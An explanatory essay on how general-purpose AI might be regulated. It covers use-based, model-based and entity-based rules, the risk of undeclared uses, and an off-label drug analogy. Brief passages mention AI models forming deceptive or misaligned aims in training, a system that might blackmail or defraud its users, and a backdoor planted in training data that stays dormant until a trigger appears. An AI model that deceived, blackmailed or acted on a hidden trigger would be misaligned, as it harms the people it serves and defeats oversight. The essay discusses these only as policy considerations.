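# Regulating uses rather than products for general-purpose AI models

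## What is being regulated: a model, a system, a use or a company

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks, and companies can build them into many different systems. The same model can write a bedtime story, rank job applicants, suggest a dose of a medicine or look for flaws in software. A mistake that would be trivial in a bedtime story can kill someone if it is in the dose of a medicine. Lawmakers who want to limit the damage can write rules for the model, for particular uses of it, for the company that trains it, or for the harm itself, whoever caused it. Much of the debate is about whether a government should certify a model once, on everyone's behalf, or require each organisation that deploys it to justify doing so for its own purpose.

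Older AI tools rarely raised the question of what to regulate. A bank that wanted to predict loan defaults trained a model on past loans, and the model did nothing else. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) trace the change to how developers train newer models. Developers of a task-specific model start with a task and a set of right answers, while developers of a language model hide some of the words in an enormous body of text and train the model to fill them in. A model that does this well has formed an internal representation of language, which people can then use for tasks it wasn't trained for.

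### Models and the systems around them

Hardly anyone uses an AI model on its own. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that the line between model and system is often unclear. It proposes defining a model narrowly, as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the specification for computing with them). A system is one or more models plus an interface for inputs and outputs, and anything else the builder connects. A company's standing instructions to its chatbot are therefore part of the system, as is a database that the chatbot consults. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content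 processing and web access.

Different product names can hide the fact that two products use the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one such pair. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A rule about the underlying model would treat the two alike, but a rule about the product on sale could treat them differently.

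Courts have already had to distinguish models from the systems built on them. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model and argued that the capacity for sexual content was inherent in that model. As Sun and colleagues recount, the court looked instead at what the two had done around the model, including how they changed its standing instructions and configured its safety constraints. The Italian data protection authority faced the opposite difficulty in 2023, when it restricted a system, ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for the personal data used to train the model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and user rights, but it did not publicly say whether it had removed the data from the model.

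### From developer to user

Several parties usually stand between a model and the person it affects. The developer, called the provider in EU law, trains the model. An adapter may train it further for a particular field, and an integrator builds it into a product. The deployer is the organisation or person who puts the resulting system to use for a purpose, and the user is whoever types the request. With a hospital dosing assistant, for example, one company trains the model, a second adapts it to clinical text, a third connects it to patient records, the hospital deploys it, and a nurse asks it a question. The patient, who bears the harm if the answer is wrong, may never learn that the system exists. But someone at home who asks a chatbot how many tablets to take is deployer, user and patient at once.

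Knowledge is spread unevenly along this chain. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model but may not know that a hospital is using it, while the hospital knows its patients and staff but very little about the training. The gap was small with task-specific tools, because developer and deployer often worked together on a single known purpose. Wang and colleagues argue that general-purpose models widen this gap, and that the law has generally been reluctant to hold the maker of a general-purpose tool liable for uses it could not foresee. For example, the inventor of the telephone is not held liable for crimes planned by phone. As part of the legal response, the European Commission requires model providers to draw up technical documentation for the companies that build on their models.

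A use can also change while the model stays the same. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, imagine a restaurant that uses a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. Later the restaurant lets the same model answer customers' questions about allergens. A mistake by the model could now kill a customer, where before it would only have made an order wrong. The developer has changed nothing and probably does not know about the new use.

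### What triggers a rule, who must act, and when

The common labels "use-based" and "model-based" describe only an AI law's trigger, the fact that makes the rule apply. A legislature still has to decide who bears the duty, and whether that duty applies before any harm or only afterwards.

A use-based rule can still place duties on developers, as a comparison of two American bills shows. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a model-based trigger, the amount of computation used in training. Developers would have had to submit safety plans in advance, and the state's attorney general could have sought damages if a developer's failure to take reasonable care led to catastrophe. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, had a use-based trigger. It covered AI that materially affected people's access to such things as jobs, loans and health care, and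 it would have required developers and distributors, as well as deployers, to write risk plans and impact assessments.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also separate a rule's trigger from its substance. They point out that a statute could use a property of a model to bring the developer's wider conduct under supervision. They prefer a trigger based on the company, and their illustrative wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

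Coglianese and Crum use the example of knives at length, and it makes three of the four kinds of trigger easier to see. For the fourth, regulation by entity, Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of banks fits better.

| Kind of regulation | What triggers the duty | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | A property of the model, such as its capabilities or training compute | A ban on carrying switchblades, whatever the owner wants one for |
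| Use-based | What someone uses the system for | A surgeon's licence, which the law demands for operating on people and not for owning a scalpel |
| Entity-based | A property of the company, such as its research spending | Banking rules that depend on the size of the bank |
| Outcome-based | A harm that has happened, or a result below a set level | Liability for wounding someone, with any knife |

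A society can adopt more than one row. All of these rules exist side by side, and a surgeon who carries a switchblade into an operating theatre could break several of them.

### Certification and justification

Certification is a finding, made before release, that a product meets a standard. It is valuable because all later users can rely on it. An electrician who installs a certified circuit breaker does not retest it, because the certifier has already tested it for the one job it does. An evaluator can test a task-specific AI model in a similar way, by setting aside examples with known answers, running the model on them and counting the mistakes. For a general-purpose model, someone must first choose which tasks the certificate should cover.

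A government can also stop a release without certifying anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, reported in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases", meaning releases of the most capable models, using criteria the administration had not specified. This is a strong form of control over models, but a hospital learns little from a model's release because it cannot know what standard, if any, the model met.

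The justification for a deployment is an argument that, for one purpose and setting, the benefit outweighs the harm and no better alternative is available. It has six parts, which the hospital's dosing assistant can illustrate.

The hospital must define a purpose narrow enough to test, such as "suggest starting doses of one blood thinner for adult inpatients" rather than "support clinical staff". It then needs evidence that patients get better doses when the tool is used for that purpose, which a high score on a medical examination does not provide. It must identify the people affected, including those for whom the tool may work badly, such as patients with failing kidneys. It must also compare the tool with the alternatives, including an ordinary dosing calculator, a pharmacist and the present routine. The safeguards might include a hard upper limit on any dose and a check by a second person.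 Finally, the hospital needs a plan for monitoring, with a named person who counts the errors and has the authority to switch the system off.

All of this leaves open who reads the document. A regulator might have to approve it in advance, or the hospital might keep it on file in case an inspector or a court asks to see it.

A general risk assessment is narrower. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*). This definition does not include benefits or alternatives. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) found that scholars and officials share no definition of the broader term "risk-based regulation" beyond using risk analysis and categories to guide regulatory decisions.

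The difference matters because a low-risk tool can still be unjustified, if it does nothing useful or something simpler does the job better, and a dangerous one can be justified, as much of surgery is. A particular law may require an assessment that also weighs benefits and alternatives, and the closer that assessment comes to covering all six parts, the less its name matters.

### Expected harm, use by use

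A calculation with invented figures shows why the use matters so much. The "units" of harm stand for whatever scale a regulator might adopt.

Suppose a model errs in 2% of requests, whatever people ask of it. Users make a million requests for stories, and a bad story does 0.01 units of harm. That gives 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 200 units. Hospitals make ten thousand requests for drug doses, and a wrong dose does 500 units of harm on average. That gives 10,000 × 0.02 × 500 = 100,000 units. In general, the expected harm H is a sum over uses:

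H = Σ (requests × error rate × harm per error)

The total harm is 100,200 units. Dosing accounts for about 1% of the requests and 99.8% of the harm. A certificate giving the model's 2% error rate would be accurate, but a novelist and a hospital would learn the same thing from it.

In this example, changing how the model is used can lower the total more than improving the model. If the developer halves the error rate everywhere, which may be very hard, the total falls to 50,100. If the hospitals instead have pharmacists check each dose, and the pharmacists catch nine errors in ten, the dosing figure falls to 10,000 units and the total to 10,200, with no change to the model. In practice, error rates would differ between uses. Wang and colleagues note that the same model can behave very differently depending on how people adapt and prompt it, even on what seems to be the same task.

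So far this is only a risk assessment, because it leaves out benefits and alternatives. Suppose doctors working without the model get 3% of the same doses wrong, causing 150,000 units of harm. The model then prevents 50,000 units of harm even without the pharmacists, which gives the hospital the beginnings of a justification for using it. Now suppose an ordinary dosing calculator gets only 0.5% wrong, causing 25,000 units of harm. The hospital can then no longer justify using the model unless it adds the pharmacists or shows some other benefit, even though the model and its error rate have not changed.

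Some uses are never declared. If ten people ask for help with a weapon, and each request has a 2% chance of causing 5,000,000 units of harm, they add 10 × 0.02 × 5,000,000 = 1,000,000 units, about ten times everything else combined. A regulator who reads every justification that deployers file will count 100,200 units and miss this million. The middle term is also now the chance of harm from a correct answer, rather than from a mistake such as a bad dose, so a more accurate model could make this part of the sum larger.

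The missing term matters here mainly because the invented figure, 5,000,000, is so large. There is little or no historical record of catastrophes from which to make a better guess.

Undeclared uses need not be malicious. A nurse on a night shift, for example, may paste a patient's details into an ordinary chatbot that the hospital never approved. Researchers writing for Brookings in January 2024 expected surveys to miss malicious uses and uses that people are embarrassed to admit. The companies that sell access to models can best see how people use them, because they hold the logs. But when a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download and run on their own machines, the developer has no logs of those uses.

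## The argument for regulating uses and the objections to it

The case for making deployers justify their uses, instead of certifying the model, rests on five premises:

1. The risk depends on the use more than on the model.
2. Tests of a model alone do not predict the harm it will do in use.
3. Someone at the point of use can justify that use and answer for it.
4. Regulators can see uses and enforce rules on them.
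5. People can notice the harm from a bad use and stop it in time.

Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to think the model is a poor thing to regulate. Even if both are true, regulating uses could be a bad policy, because it might put duties on people who cannot carry them out or whom nobody can monitor. Advocates tend to argue for one or two of the premises and assume the rest. A premise can also hold for one kind of harm, such as wrong drug doses, and fail for another, such as help with a weapon.

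### Premise 1: the risk depends on the use more than on the model

Writing one law for a whole class of AI was easier when every system in the class did a similar job. Tools that score tenants, borrowers and job applicants all inform decisions about people, so they all raise worries about discrimination and about whether those people can learn the reasons for a decision. Wang and colleagues point out that the uses of a general-purpose model have no such similarity. A children's story may contain unsuitable content, a legal brief may cite invented cases or leak client secrets, and software may have security holes. A rule that applies to the model whatever its use has to ignore these differences and rely on technical features, such as the model's size or the computation used to train it. The resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not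 Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* adds that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one.

Sometimes even the request looks the same whether the use is good or bad. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* discusses the US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake reviews, which the commission does not enforce against the makers of the models spammers use. According to the essay, probably no model could tell a real customer from a spammer when both ask for help with a review. They differ in whether they have used the product, which the model cannot check.

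Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes anyone who hurts someone with a hammer, but it has no separate regime for how companies make hammers. Similarly, American legislators left alone the technical protocols behind websites and email, and held people responsible for how they used them. Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, so lighter duties on developers would benefit his employer. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to examine the analogy closely.

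Unlike a hammer, an AI model can have tendencies of its own. Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that some risks "irreducibly, come from the model". Ball and Ramakrishnan give the examples of deception and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Such properties form during training, before there is any use to regulate. Regulating users also makes little sense if the system might blackmail or defraud them.

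*Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024), from the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, raises a different objection. It responds to companies such as Nvidia and IBM, which had suggested leaving airline AI to airline regulators, medical AI to medical regulators, and so on. The group argues that this approach worked when each AI tool had one job, but that people can misuse a general-purpose model in many sectors at once, and that some new capabilities will fall outside every existing regulator's field. It wants a central regulator that sets stricter requirements for more capable models.

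Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves provide part of the reply. They write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se", because safety usually depends on the systems and processes around the model. Suppose a developer has a powerful autonomous model without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with it. Each might be fairly safe alone but not when the two work together. They also grant that a use-based rule could cover a developer that ran its own model to make money on financial markets.

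So the premise holds in a weaker form, that a model's properties alone do not determine how risky it is. But "use" then has to include what the developer does with the model inside its own company, which a law covering only customers' uses would leave out.

### Premise 2: tests of a model alone do not predict the harm it will do in use

According to Wang and colleagues, someone who evaluates a single-purpose model, such as one that predicts loan defaults, has three advantages. The task makes it obvious what to measure. The model will receive only one kind of input, so the evaluator can cover the range. And another evaluator with the same data should get the same result. Evaluators of a general-purpose model have none of these advantages, so they measure broad abilities such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions that may look little like the work people give the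 model. Whoever deploys the model then adds instructions and perhaps further training, and the employees who use it may or may not check its output.

Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, goes further, arguing that a regulator who relied on testing before release would have to foresee every harmful task, every setting and every tool the system might use, including tools not yet built. He would rather have independent assessors continuously monitor how systems behave in real use. He too has an interest in the matter, as a co-founder of Arena, which evaluates AI models.

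All of this is persuasive about average performance, which is what a hospital needs to know. A government worried about biological weapons needs to know, before release, whether the model can give serious help at all when expert testers try hard to get it. The answer does not depend much on which hospitals or schools later buy the model. Wang and colleagues criticise SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, for asking developers to assess models without regard to the people and organisations that would use them. Their criticism is right about predicting everyday harm, but it is much weaker against testing for the worst a model can do.

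Such a search can establish that a model is dangerous, if testers get real help with a weapon, but it cannot rule the danger out. Someone else may later succeed where the testers failed by training the model further, connecting it to new tools or giving it longer to work on each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that this extra time reliably improves performance on many tasks. They also warn against a law that applies only once a developer has found a dangerous property, because it would give developers a reason not to look.

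Tests of the model alone can therefore give a government grounds to hold it back, but they cannot show that a hospital should use it. Stoica's position is close to this, as he would keep pre-release tests as a baseline.

### Premise 3: someone at the point of use can justify that use and answer for it

To justify its dosing assistant, a hospital needs information that only the model's developer has. Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, proposed that developers selling a model for high-risk uses, such as hiring or medicine, should have to give the customer a copy of it, along with documentation of the data and training. Companies that sell general-purpose models usually keep them on their own computers and charge customers for each request. With a copy, the customer could test the model without paying for every request, set other AI models to attack it,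 or cut parts out of it. In return, the customer would bear full responsibility for the results.

Engler puts the responsibility there because, he argues, good design by the developer cannot settle whether a particular application should exist. For example, someone other than the developer decides whether to use a language model to grade essays. Engler was writing about drafts of the EU AI Act, and the EU later required developers to provide documentation but not the model itself.

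A copy of the model would be useful to a large bank with its own AI researchers but would do little for a clinic. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that users generally cannot detect the dangerous properties that form in training or deal competently with the risks. They describe an attack in which someone plants messages in the training data so that the model works normally until a particular trigger appears. A clinic could test such a model for months without hitting the trigger, and then in good faith sign a justification for using it.

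It may also be hard to determine who was at fault for an injury. Wang and colleagues draw a comparison with the law on component parts, under which the maker of a part is liable if the part was defective, if building it into the product made it defective, or if the maker took a substantial role in that work. The rule depends on being able to tell the part from the product. When a company trains a model further for its own purposes, it alters the part, and a court has to work out who changed what and whether the change led to the injury. This makes lawsuits long and expensive, though not impossible. Product law already lets the injured person recover from any company in the supply chain and leave the companies to argue over who pays.

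None of this helps when the person using the model is the wrongdoer, as Engler acknowledges. He calls fake pornography of real people, harassment and disinformation "proliferation harms", and expects his proposal to make them slightly worse because more people would have copies of the models.

#### Binding a model to its purposes

Another way to defend the premise is to require whoever trains a model to state its purpose, and to hold everyone who later obtains the model to that purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) propose this for European law in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*. European law already has a similar principle for personal data. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation must say why it is collecting people's data and may not then use the data for a purpose incompatible with that reason.

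Their main example is a university hospital that trains a model to detect depression and anxiety from recordings of patients' voices. The patients volunteer because they want psychiatric care to improve. The hospital then sells the model to an insurance company, which runs it on people who phone its hotline and uses the results to assess their risk. If the hospital has anonymised the model properly, the GDPR does not restrict the sale. It does cover the insurer's use of the model on a caller, but the caller may have to consent to get insurance at all. Anyone whose voice the insurer can record is at risk, and most of these people are not the patients whom the data rules protected.

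Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier offer two definitions to close the gap:

- Purpose limitation for models means that people may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected.
- Purpose limitation for training datasets means that anyone who trains a model on a dataset must be able to prove why the data was originally collected, and must keep to that purpose.

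The developer would also have to assess in advance how others might reuse the model, including in unintended ways. If any likely reuse was high-risk, the developer would have to register the model with a public authority. It would also need the authority's approval before publishing the model for anyone to download. The authority could instead require "hosted access", under which the developer would keep the model on its own computers and admit only users whose purposes matched the registered one.

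This works well for the voice model, which has one purpose, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a model trained on a large part of the internet. People wrote those pages for purposes as different as selling cars and mourning relatives, and hardly any wrote them to train an AI model. A strict reading of the first definition would forbid general-purpose models altogether, while a loose reading would let a developer register a purpose such as "assisting users", which excludes almost nothing. Enforcement is also a problem, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier themselves call the GDPR's existing version of the principle "rather toothless". Hosted access is probably the most useful part of the proposal for general-purpose models, because it gives one party both the records of use and the power to refuse.

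### Premise 4: regulators can see uses and enforce rules on them

Perault argues that most of the law needed for enforcement already exists. Fraud, civil rights violations and deceptive trade practices are illegal whether or not the offender uses AI. Prosecutors may need technical training, and agencies may need to share more information, but he sees no need for a new regime governing how developers build models.

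"Regulating uses" can mean two things, which Dean Ball (of Ball and Ramakrishnan) distinguishes in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. Rules on use govern AI in particular settings, such as classrooms, police departments and insurance companies. Rules on conduct, which Ball prefers, apply to an act whatever the tool. His example is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o, at which the model guessed a researcher's mood from his phone's camera. The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Ball thinks this makes no sense, because anyone may lawfully look at a face and guess what the person is feeling. But software can score every face in an office all day, which no manager could do, and that difference in scale may justify a different rule.

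A duty to justify a deployment is a rule on use, but existing law on conduct does not generally impose one. It punishes fraud, for example, but does not generally require a hospital to compare its dosing assistant with a calculator before using it. Advocates of such a duty therefore cannot simply rely on Perault's argument that the law already exists.

Regulating uses also means overseeing many more organisations than regulating developers does. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms developing frontier models in 2025, while the organisations that use such models are spread across the whole economy. To illustrate with invented figures, an agency that can examine 500 files a year could review each of ten developers about once a week, but each of 100,000 deployers only once in 200 years.

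Deployers would have to complete paperwork whether or not anyone read it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this requirement would put some businesses off AI and lead others to leave decisions about it to senior managers, although a new general-purpose technology usually spreads best through scattered experiments. On their reading, Texas's HB 1709 might have covered even a job advertisement on social media. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer whom Ball quotes and disagrees with, expects policing uses to lead to "universal surveillance".

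Legislators would also have to know which uses to list. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that they can, since future models may create new kinds of scientific and commercial activity, and most legislators are generalists with little time for the subject. Even a familiar use may fall under more than one regulator. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) gives the example of companies that use AI to charge customers different prices for the same product. The data collection harms people's privacy and the higher prices cost them money, so a privacy authority and a consumer authority could each claim the case, or each leave it to the other.

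#### Making firms find their own risks

Coglianese and Crum accept that a regulator will never know enough about a tool with this many functions, and they consider which kinds of rule could still work. Detailed instructions about how to build or use a model could not work, because the regulator would have to foresee its uses. Performance standards can work when a company uses a general-purpose model for one narrow task, such as checking legal citations, but not once the task broadens. Mandatory disclosure works only if someone can understand what a firm discloses, and most consumers cannot follow the technical documents that developers now publish.

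They prefer management-based regulation, in which the law requires each firm to identify the risks of its tools, write a plan for managing them, carry it out and revise it as problems appear. Government or independent auditors then check the plan and whether the firm follows it. Regulators already use this method in other industries where the risks vary too much for uniform rules.

This method helps with regulating uses because the hospital does the detailed work and the agency needs to inspect only a sample, preferably from the uses where mistakes are most serious. It doesn't remove the problem of numbers, though. Coglianese and Crum warn that a firm's managers may slacken if nobody is paying attention, and they say that regulators will need money and very good staff. The method also doesn't settle who should write the plans. Coglianese and Crum intend it for developers as well as users,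 so it could equally well be part of a regime that isn't use-based.

#### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have regulators concentrate on the few companies at the frontier. Their illustrative law would cover companies that spent more than $1 billion on research in the previous year or plan to in the current one. They chose spending partly because it changes more slowly than the technology and because a generalist legislator can understand it. A threshold this high would also exempt the start-ups that Perault worries about.

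Such a company's obligations are left open. Light regulation might require it to report regularly on dangerous new capabilities in any of its models and on how it tested for them. This would avoid a persistent difficulty with rules about models, which is deciding when a modified model counts as a new one. Stricter regulation might require continuous inspection and strict security clearances for staff, as at nuclear power plants. In either case, the regulator could look at dangers outside the models themselves, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a foreign government stealing a secret algorithm.

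This could fail in two obvious ways. A company might divide its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about that, because banking and labour law already have tests for treating connected firms as one, and an attempt would be conspicuous with so few firms at the frontier. They worry more that dangerous capabilities will spread to developers who spend far less. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those developers.

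The Responsible AI Act of 2025, a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, also uses a $1 billion threshold, but it exempts developers that spend less than that amount on training. Training is only part of a research budget, so this threshold would regulate fewer companies than the same threshold applied to all research spending.

Entity-based regulation is strongest on risks that start inside a handful of companies and that no customer could see, which is where premise 4 is weakest. It does little for the hospital, because a developer's good security doesn't show whether the dosing assistant is better than a calculator. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose it only for frontier developers, and they accept that some rules on uses may be justified.

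### Premise 5: people can notice the harm from a bad use and stop it in time

Medicine already depends on something like this premise, since doctors may prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses and regulators rely on people to notice when patients are harmed. For AI, Stoica would combine continuous assessment with legal protection for companies that monitor their systems in good faith, disclose incidents and fix problems quickly. This seems reasonable for errors that come one at a time, because a hospital that counts wrong doses can switch the assistant off after the first few.

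How much harm happens first depends on how many people the system serves:

errors before shutdown = requests per day × error rate × days until someone stops it

If a problem with the 2% error rate from the earlier example takes 30 days to notice, a hospital that asks for 50 doses a day will have 50 × 0.02 × 30 = 30 errors. A public chatbot that answers a million questions a day about medicines will have 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 30 = 600,000 errors, many of them in answers to people at home, where nobody is counting errors.

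A fault in a popular model can also appear in many deployments at once, while each deployer sees only its own few cases. Deployers would have to add their findings to a common record before anyone could recognise the pattern. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare widely used AI systems to large banks because one successful attack could disrupt businesses in every industry.

Some harms are done before monitoring can begin. Wang and colleagues mention AI-generated sexual images of real people, which anyone can produce instantly, cheaply and in large numbers. A successful biological attack would be far worse. Coglianese and Crum observe that liability applies only after someone has been hurt, and that uncertainty about how courts will rule weakens it as a deterrent. They would keep liability as one part of a larger scheme.

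#### Stopping the harm somewhere else

Wang and colleagues suggest looking at all the steps that must happen before a harm occurs, which they call the risk chain. For a biological weapon, someone must form the intention, have an idea, turn it into data such as a genome, make a live organism from the data, grow and test it, and release it. The later steps need materials, equipment and skill. Governments can screen orders for biological materials, license researchers and secure laboratories without regulating the AI model.

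Whether this is enough depends on which step the existing rules rely on. Controls on materials may keep working even if AI makes the knowledge easy to get, but controls on knowledge, such as leaving a method's details out of a published paper, may not. Wang and colleagues also say AI could weaken the whole chain by merging several steps into one, finding routes that use ordinary materials instead of restricted ones, or making everything faster and cheaper. Regulators would have to keep checking whether the barriers still work.

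#### When a rule about the technology is justified

For cases where this is not enough, Wang and colleagues allow rules based on a model's technical properties, on three conditions:

- A rule that ignores the technology and addresses the harm directly would be demonstrably impractical.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh the harm it does.

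Nuclear safety illustrates the first condition, because no one would rely on lawsuits after a meltdown. For the second, they suggest requiring image generators to filter out sexual images of real people, a well-documented harm that comes directly from what the software can do. Their example of the third is facial recognition. Some American states and cities have banned government use of it after deciding that the dangers outweighed the security benefits.

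The conditions are sensible for harms that have already occurred somewhere, but they are harder to apply to the catastrophes that make premise 5 doubtful. Wang and colleagues want the risk to be evidence-based, yet they accept that catastrophes often have little or no historical record. A strict regulator could conclude that the evidence is insufficient until the first disaster happens, while a lenient one could decide that every capable model meets the conditions. Wang and colleagues treat biological weapons as a serious candidate for such rules, but they do not say how much evidence a regulator should require.

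## How drug law treats uses that were never approved

American medicine has for decades combined certification with professional judgement. A drug company must prove that its product works for a particular condition before selling it, but doctors may then prescribe it for other conditions without asking the regulator. Researchers have measured how often doctors prescribe off-label in this way and how many of their patients come to harm. The practice is therefore a good test of premise 3, that someone at the point of use can justify the use, and premise 5, that people will notice the harm in time.

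### Approval for one condition at a time

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, approves drugs for specific uses rather than in general. A company chooses a condition and a group of patients, tests the drug on them and submits the results. If the FDA agrees that the drug is safe and effective for that use, it approves the drug together with a label, a long official document that lists the approved uses, doses, warnings and contraindications (situations where the risk outweighs any possible benefit). To add a second condition, the company must submit evidence about that condition.

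The FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025), a guidance document for drug and device companies, gives the reasons. Evidence that a drug works for one condition does not guarantee that it works for another. Congress also decided, after several public health disasters, that punishing companies once harm had occurred was not enough. And a patient who takes a useless drug may have no side effects but still lose the chance to take one that works.

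Some of the evidence from a drug's approved use carries over to unapproved uses. If adults with depression tolerate a dose well, adults with insomnia probably will too, although that doesn't show that the drug helps them sleep. So when a doctor prescribes a drug off-label, its ingredients, dose range and common side effects are already known.

After the FDA approves a drug, it has little say over how doctors use it. Congress wrote this principle into law for medical devices in section 396 of title 21 of the US Code, which bars the FDA from interfering when a practitioner prescribes a legally marketed device to a patient for any condition. No section is as explicit about drugs, but the FDA has long taken the same position, and the states rather than the federal government license doctors.

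In 2020 the FDA banned electric shock devices for treating self-injury and aggression but left similar devices lawful for other purposes, such as helping people quit smoking. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2021 because it read the law as letting the agency ban a device altogether but not for one particular use. Congress changed the law the next year to allow bans on particular uses.

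Doctors' freedom to prescribe drugs has limits too. The FDA's guidance mentions controlled-substance laws and state licensing rules, among others. Congress has also made it a crime to distribute human growth hormone for uses the government has not authorised.

### Who checks an unapproved use

Trazodone shows how the checks work on an ordinary prescription. In 1981, the FDA approved it only for major depression. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) uses a national household survey to estimate that Americans filled about 24 million trazodone prescriptions in 2019. At least 85% were for something other than depression, mainly insomnia.

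The doctor is the first check on an unapproved use, and for many patients the only one. A doctor who looks up trazodone for insomnia will find that the American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises against it and the American College of Physicians found too little evidence that it works, but that two systematic reviews concluded it does. Many doctors may not realise that a use is unapproved and needs looking up. American Medical News (2009) reported on a national survey in which doctors correctly identified whether a drug was approved for a given condition about half the time, roughly what they would achieve by guessing.

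Insurers may refuse to pay for an off-label use. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, generally covers one only if it is supported by at least one of several named compendia, reference works that summarise the evidence on each drug, such as the widely used DRUGDEX. In principle, this lets an outsider block payment for badly supported uses. But Kadiyala and colleagues found that when insurers paid for trazodone, they paid about $10.66 for an off-label prescription and $9.64 for an on-label one, a difference that could be due to chance. The big databases of insurance claims do not link a prescription to the condition it was for, and an insurer would have little reason to investigate a ten-dollar payment. Patients paid the full price of a third of the off-label prescriptions. Insurers may have refused some of those claims, but the patients still got the drug.

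Insurers have more reason to look closely at expensive drugs, but closer scrutiny doesn't always make their decisions follow the evidence. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) cites a Swiss study of requests for cancer treatments, 57% of which were off-label. Patients were no more likely to be reimbursed when clinical trials supported the request.

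Courts hear malpractice claims only after a patient has been injured. The patient must generally prove that the doctor fell below the standard of competent colleagues and that this caused the harm. Prescribing off-label is not negligent in itself. Trazodone was the most commonly prescribed drug for insomnia in 2019, so a patient who was given it would struggle to show that the doctor had departed from normal practice. A patient who sleeps no better has nothing worth suing over. Malpractice suits are therefore better at catching unusual uses that injure patients than common uses that don't work.

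### What the company may promote

The FDA can still act against the company through the concept of intended use. A company breaks the law if it sells a drug intended for an unapproved use, even if the FDA has approved the same drug for another use. The regulations define intended use by the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the label (quoted from the device version, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*). In practice, the FDA looks at what the company has said and done, and does not have to prove what its managers privately hoped.

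When the FDA revised these regulations, one commenter argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence of intent. The FDA disagreed in the Federal Register (2021), saying it could use any relevant source, which may include a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. But according to The National Law Review, courts have nearly always relied on promotional claims. Under the revised regulations, a maker's knowledge that its drug is used for an unapproved purpose is not enough to establish intent. A maker of trazodone may keep selling it knowing that most of its pills go to people with insomnia, provided it does not promote them for sleep.

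The best-known case about promotion concerns Alfred Caronia, a sales representative for the maker of Xyrem. According to Midpage's *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the FDA had approved Xyrem for narcolepsy with cataplexy (sudden muscle weakness) and for excessive daytime sleepiness. The FDA also required its most serious kind of warning and a centralised distribution system. In recorded meetings in late 2005, Caronia promoted the drug to doctors for other conditions and patient groups. A jury convicted him of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug, here meaning roughly a drug whose label lacks adequate directions for the use the company intends.

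In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the Second Circuit threw out a conviction by two votes to one, holding that the government cannot prosecute companies or their representatives simply for speech that promotes a lawful off-label use of an approved drug. The majority thought it made little sense to let doctors prescribe off-label while restricting what they could hear about it. Judge Livingston dissented, regarding a seller's words as ordinary evidence of how the seller intends a product to be used. She also feared that the ruling undermined the whole system of drug approval.

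The ruling binds federal courts only in Connecticut, New York and Vermont, and it does not protect false or misleading claims. vLex's *Second Circuit Invalidates Misbranding Conspiracy Conviction On First Amendment Grounds* (2012) adds that prosecutors might still use speech promoting an unapproved use as evidence of intended use, as long as the speech is not itself the crime. Livingston's worry is still serious, because a company that can freely promote an unapproved use has much less reason to pay for the trials that approval requires.

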